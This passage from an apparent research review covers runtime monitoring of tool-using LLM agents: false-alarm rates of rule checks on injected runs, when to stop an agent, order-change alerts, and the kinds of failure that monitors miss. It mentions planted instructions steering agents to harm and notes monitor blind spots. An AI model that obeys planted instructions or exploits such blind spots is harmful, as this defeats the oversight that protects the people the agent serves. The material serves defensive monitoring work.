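*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such rules raise false alarms. It applied five general rules, each requiring a step such as approval before a type of risky action, to recordings of GPT-4o agents. The rules flagged 70.1% of the runs in which planted instructions had led the agent to do harm, but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. At these rates, if one refund run in 100 were harmful, 10,000 runs would produce about 70 correct alarms and 2,900 false ones.

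The main cause was that the recordings contained no approvals, so the rules treated every risky action as unapproved. On banking tasks, where ordinary work involves moving money, they flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs. The shop can avoid much of this by logging each approval with its order number, amount and time.

Kekatos and colleagues found that an alarm came before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the harmful runs, and only at that call in another 17.7%. A monitor that checks each call before it runs could act in time in both cases, but one that reads the log afterwards would be too late.

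Checking rules at runtime seems to add little computing time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports microseconds per event, excluding model and network time. Comparable figures are scarce, though, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no overhead figures for five of six enforcement systems. Writing good rules probably takes more effort than running them, since it requires someone who knows the procedure well.

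Stopping an agent can cause harm, as Elkoussy and Perez point out. If the monitor ends a run after the agent pays a customer but before it records the payment, the next agent may pay the customer again. The safest place to stop is just before an irreversible action, where the system can hold the payment and ask a person. If the payment has already been made, the system should record it before raising the alarm.

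### Alerts when the usual order changes

The shop could also look for changes in the agent's behavior that break no written rule. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds a compact map of which action follows which in past runs, and uses it to predict failures and stop runs early. A simpler version is to count unusual transitions. If the agent normally asks about damage before checking the date in 2% of runs, the shop would expect about 10 such cases in a week with 500 runs, with a standard deviation of about 3. An alert set at 20 cases would rarely go off by chance. Unlike the trajectory scores in the Princeton study, it would identify which steps had switched order.

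This kind of alert needs a tool that can count over time. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods, basic temporal logic can express rules about order but not rates over a rolling window. The alert also treats past behaviour as normal, so it won't go off if the agent has been skipping an approval since its first day.

### Failures that order checks miss

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, attributing 44.2% to system design, 32.3% to misalignment between agents and 23.5% to poor verification of the task. None of these categories isolates failures caused by badly arranged prompts. An earlier version called the system design category "specification issues" and put it at 41.77%, the figure that *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites.

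This category is much broader than structural sensitivity because it includes ambiguous prompts and badly defined roles, which would cause problems in any layout. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives the same three totals and puts disobeying the task specification at 11.8%. That figure doesn't measure structural sensitivity either, because an agent can disobey a clear instruction wherever it appears in the prompt. Confusing layouts could also cause some of the failures in the other two categories. To find out, a researcher would have to rerun the failed tasks with the same instructions in a different order.

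Reading failed runs by hand is still a good way to find out which rules are missing, and a small sample can reveal most types of failure. The 2026 study *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 specific types. Random samples of 50 runs were enough to find about 81% of the types, but finding nearly all of them took about 2,000 runs.

Many failures raise no error. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that 75% of failures were plausible-looking but unusable answers. A monitor catches only violations of written rules, so a wrong answer passes if the steps leading to it were in the right order. Qwen3-Next-80B, for example, had the second-highest unaided compliance of the seven models above but answered fewer than half the tasks correctly. A refund agent that misreads the price can pay the wrong amount without breaking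 any rule about order.

To catch such errors, someone has to compare finished refunds with the original records. If the shop checks 300 randomly chosen refunds and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong.
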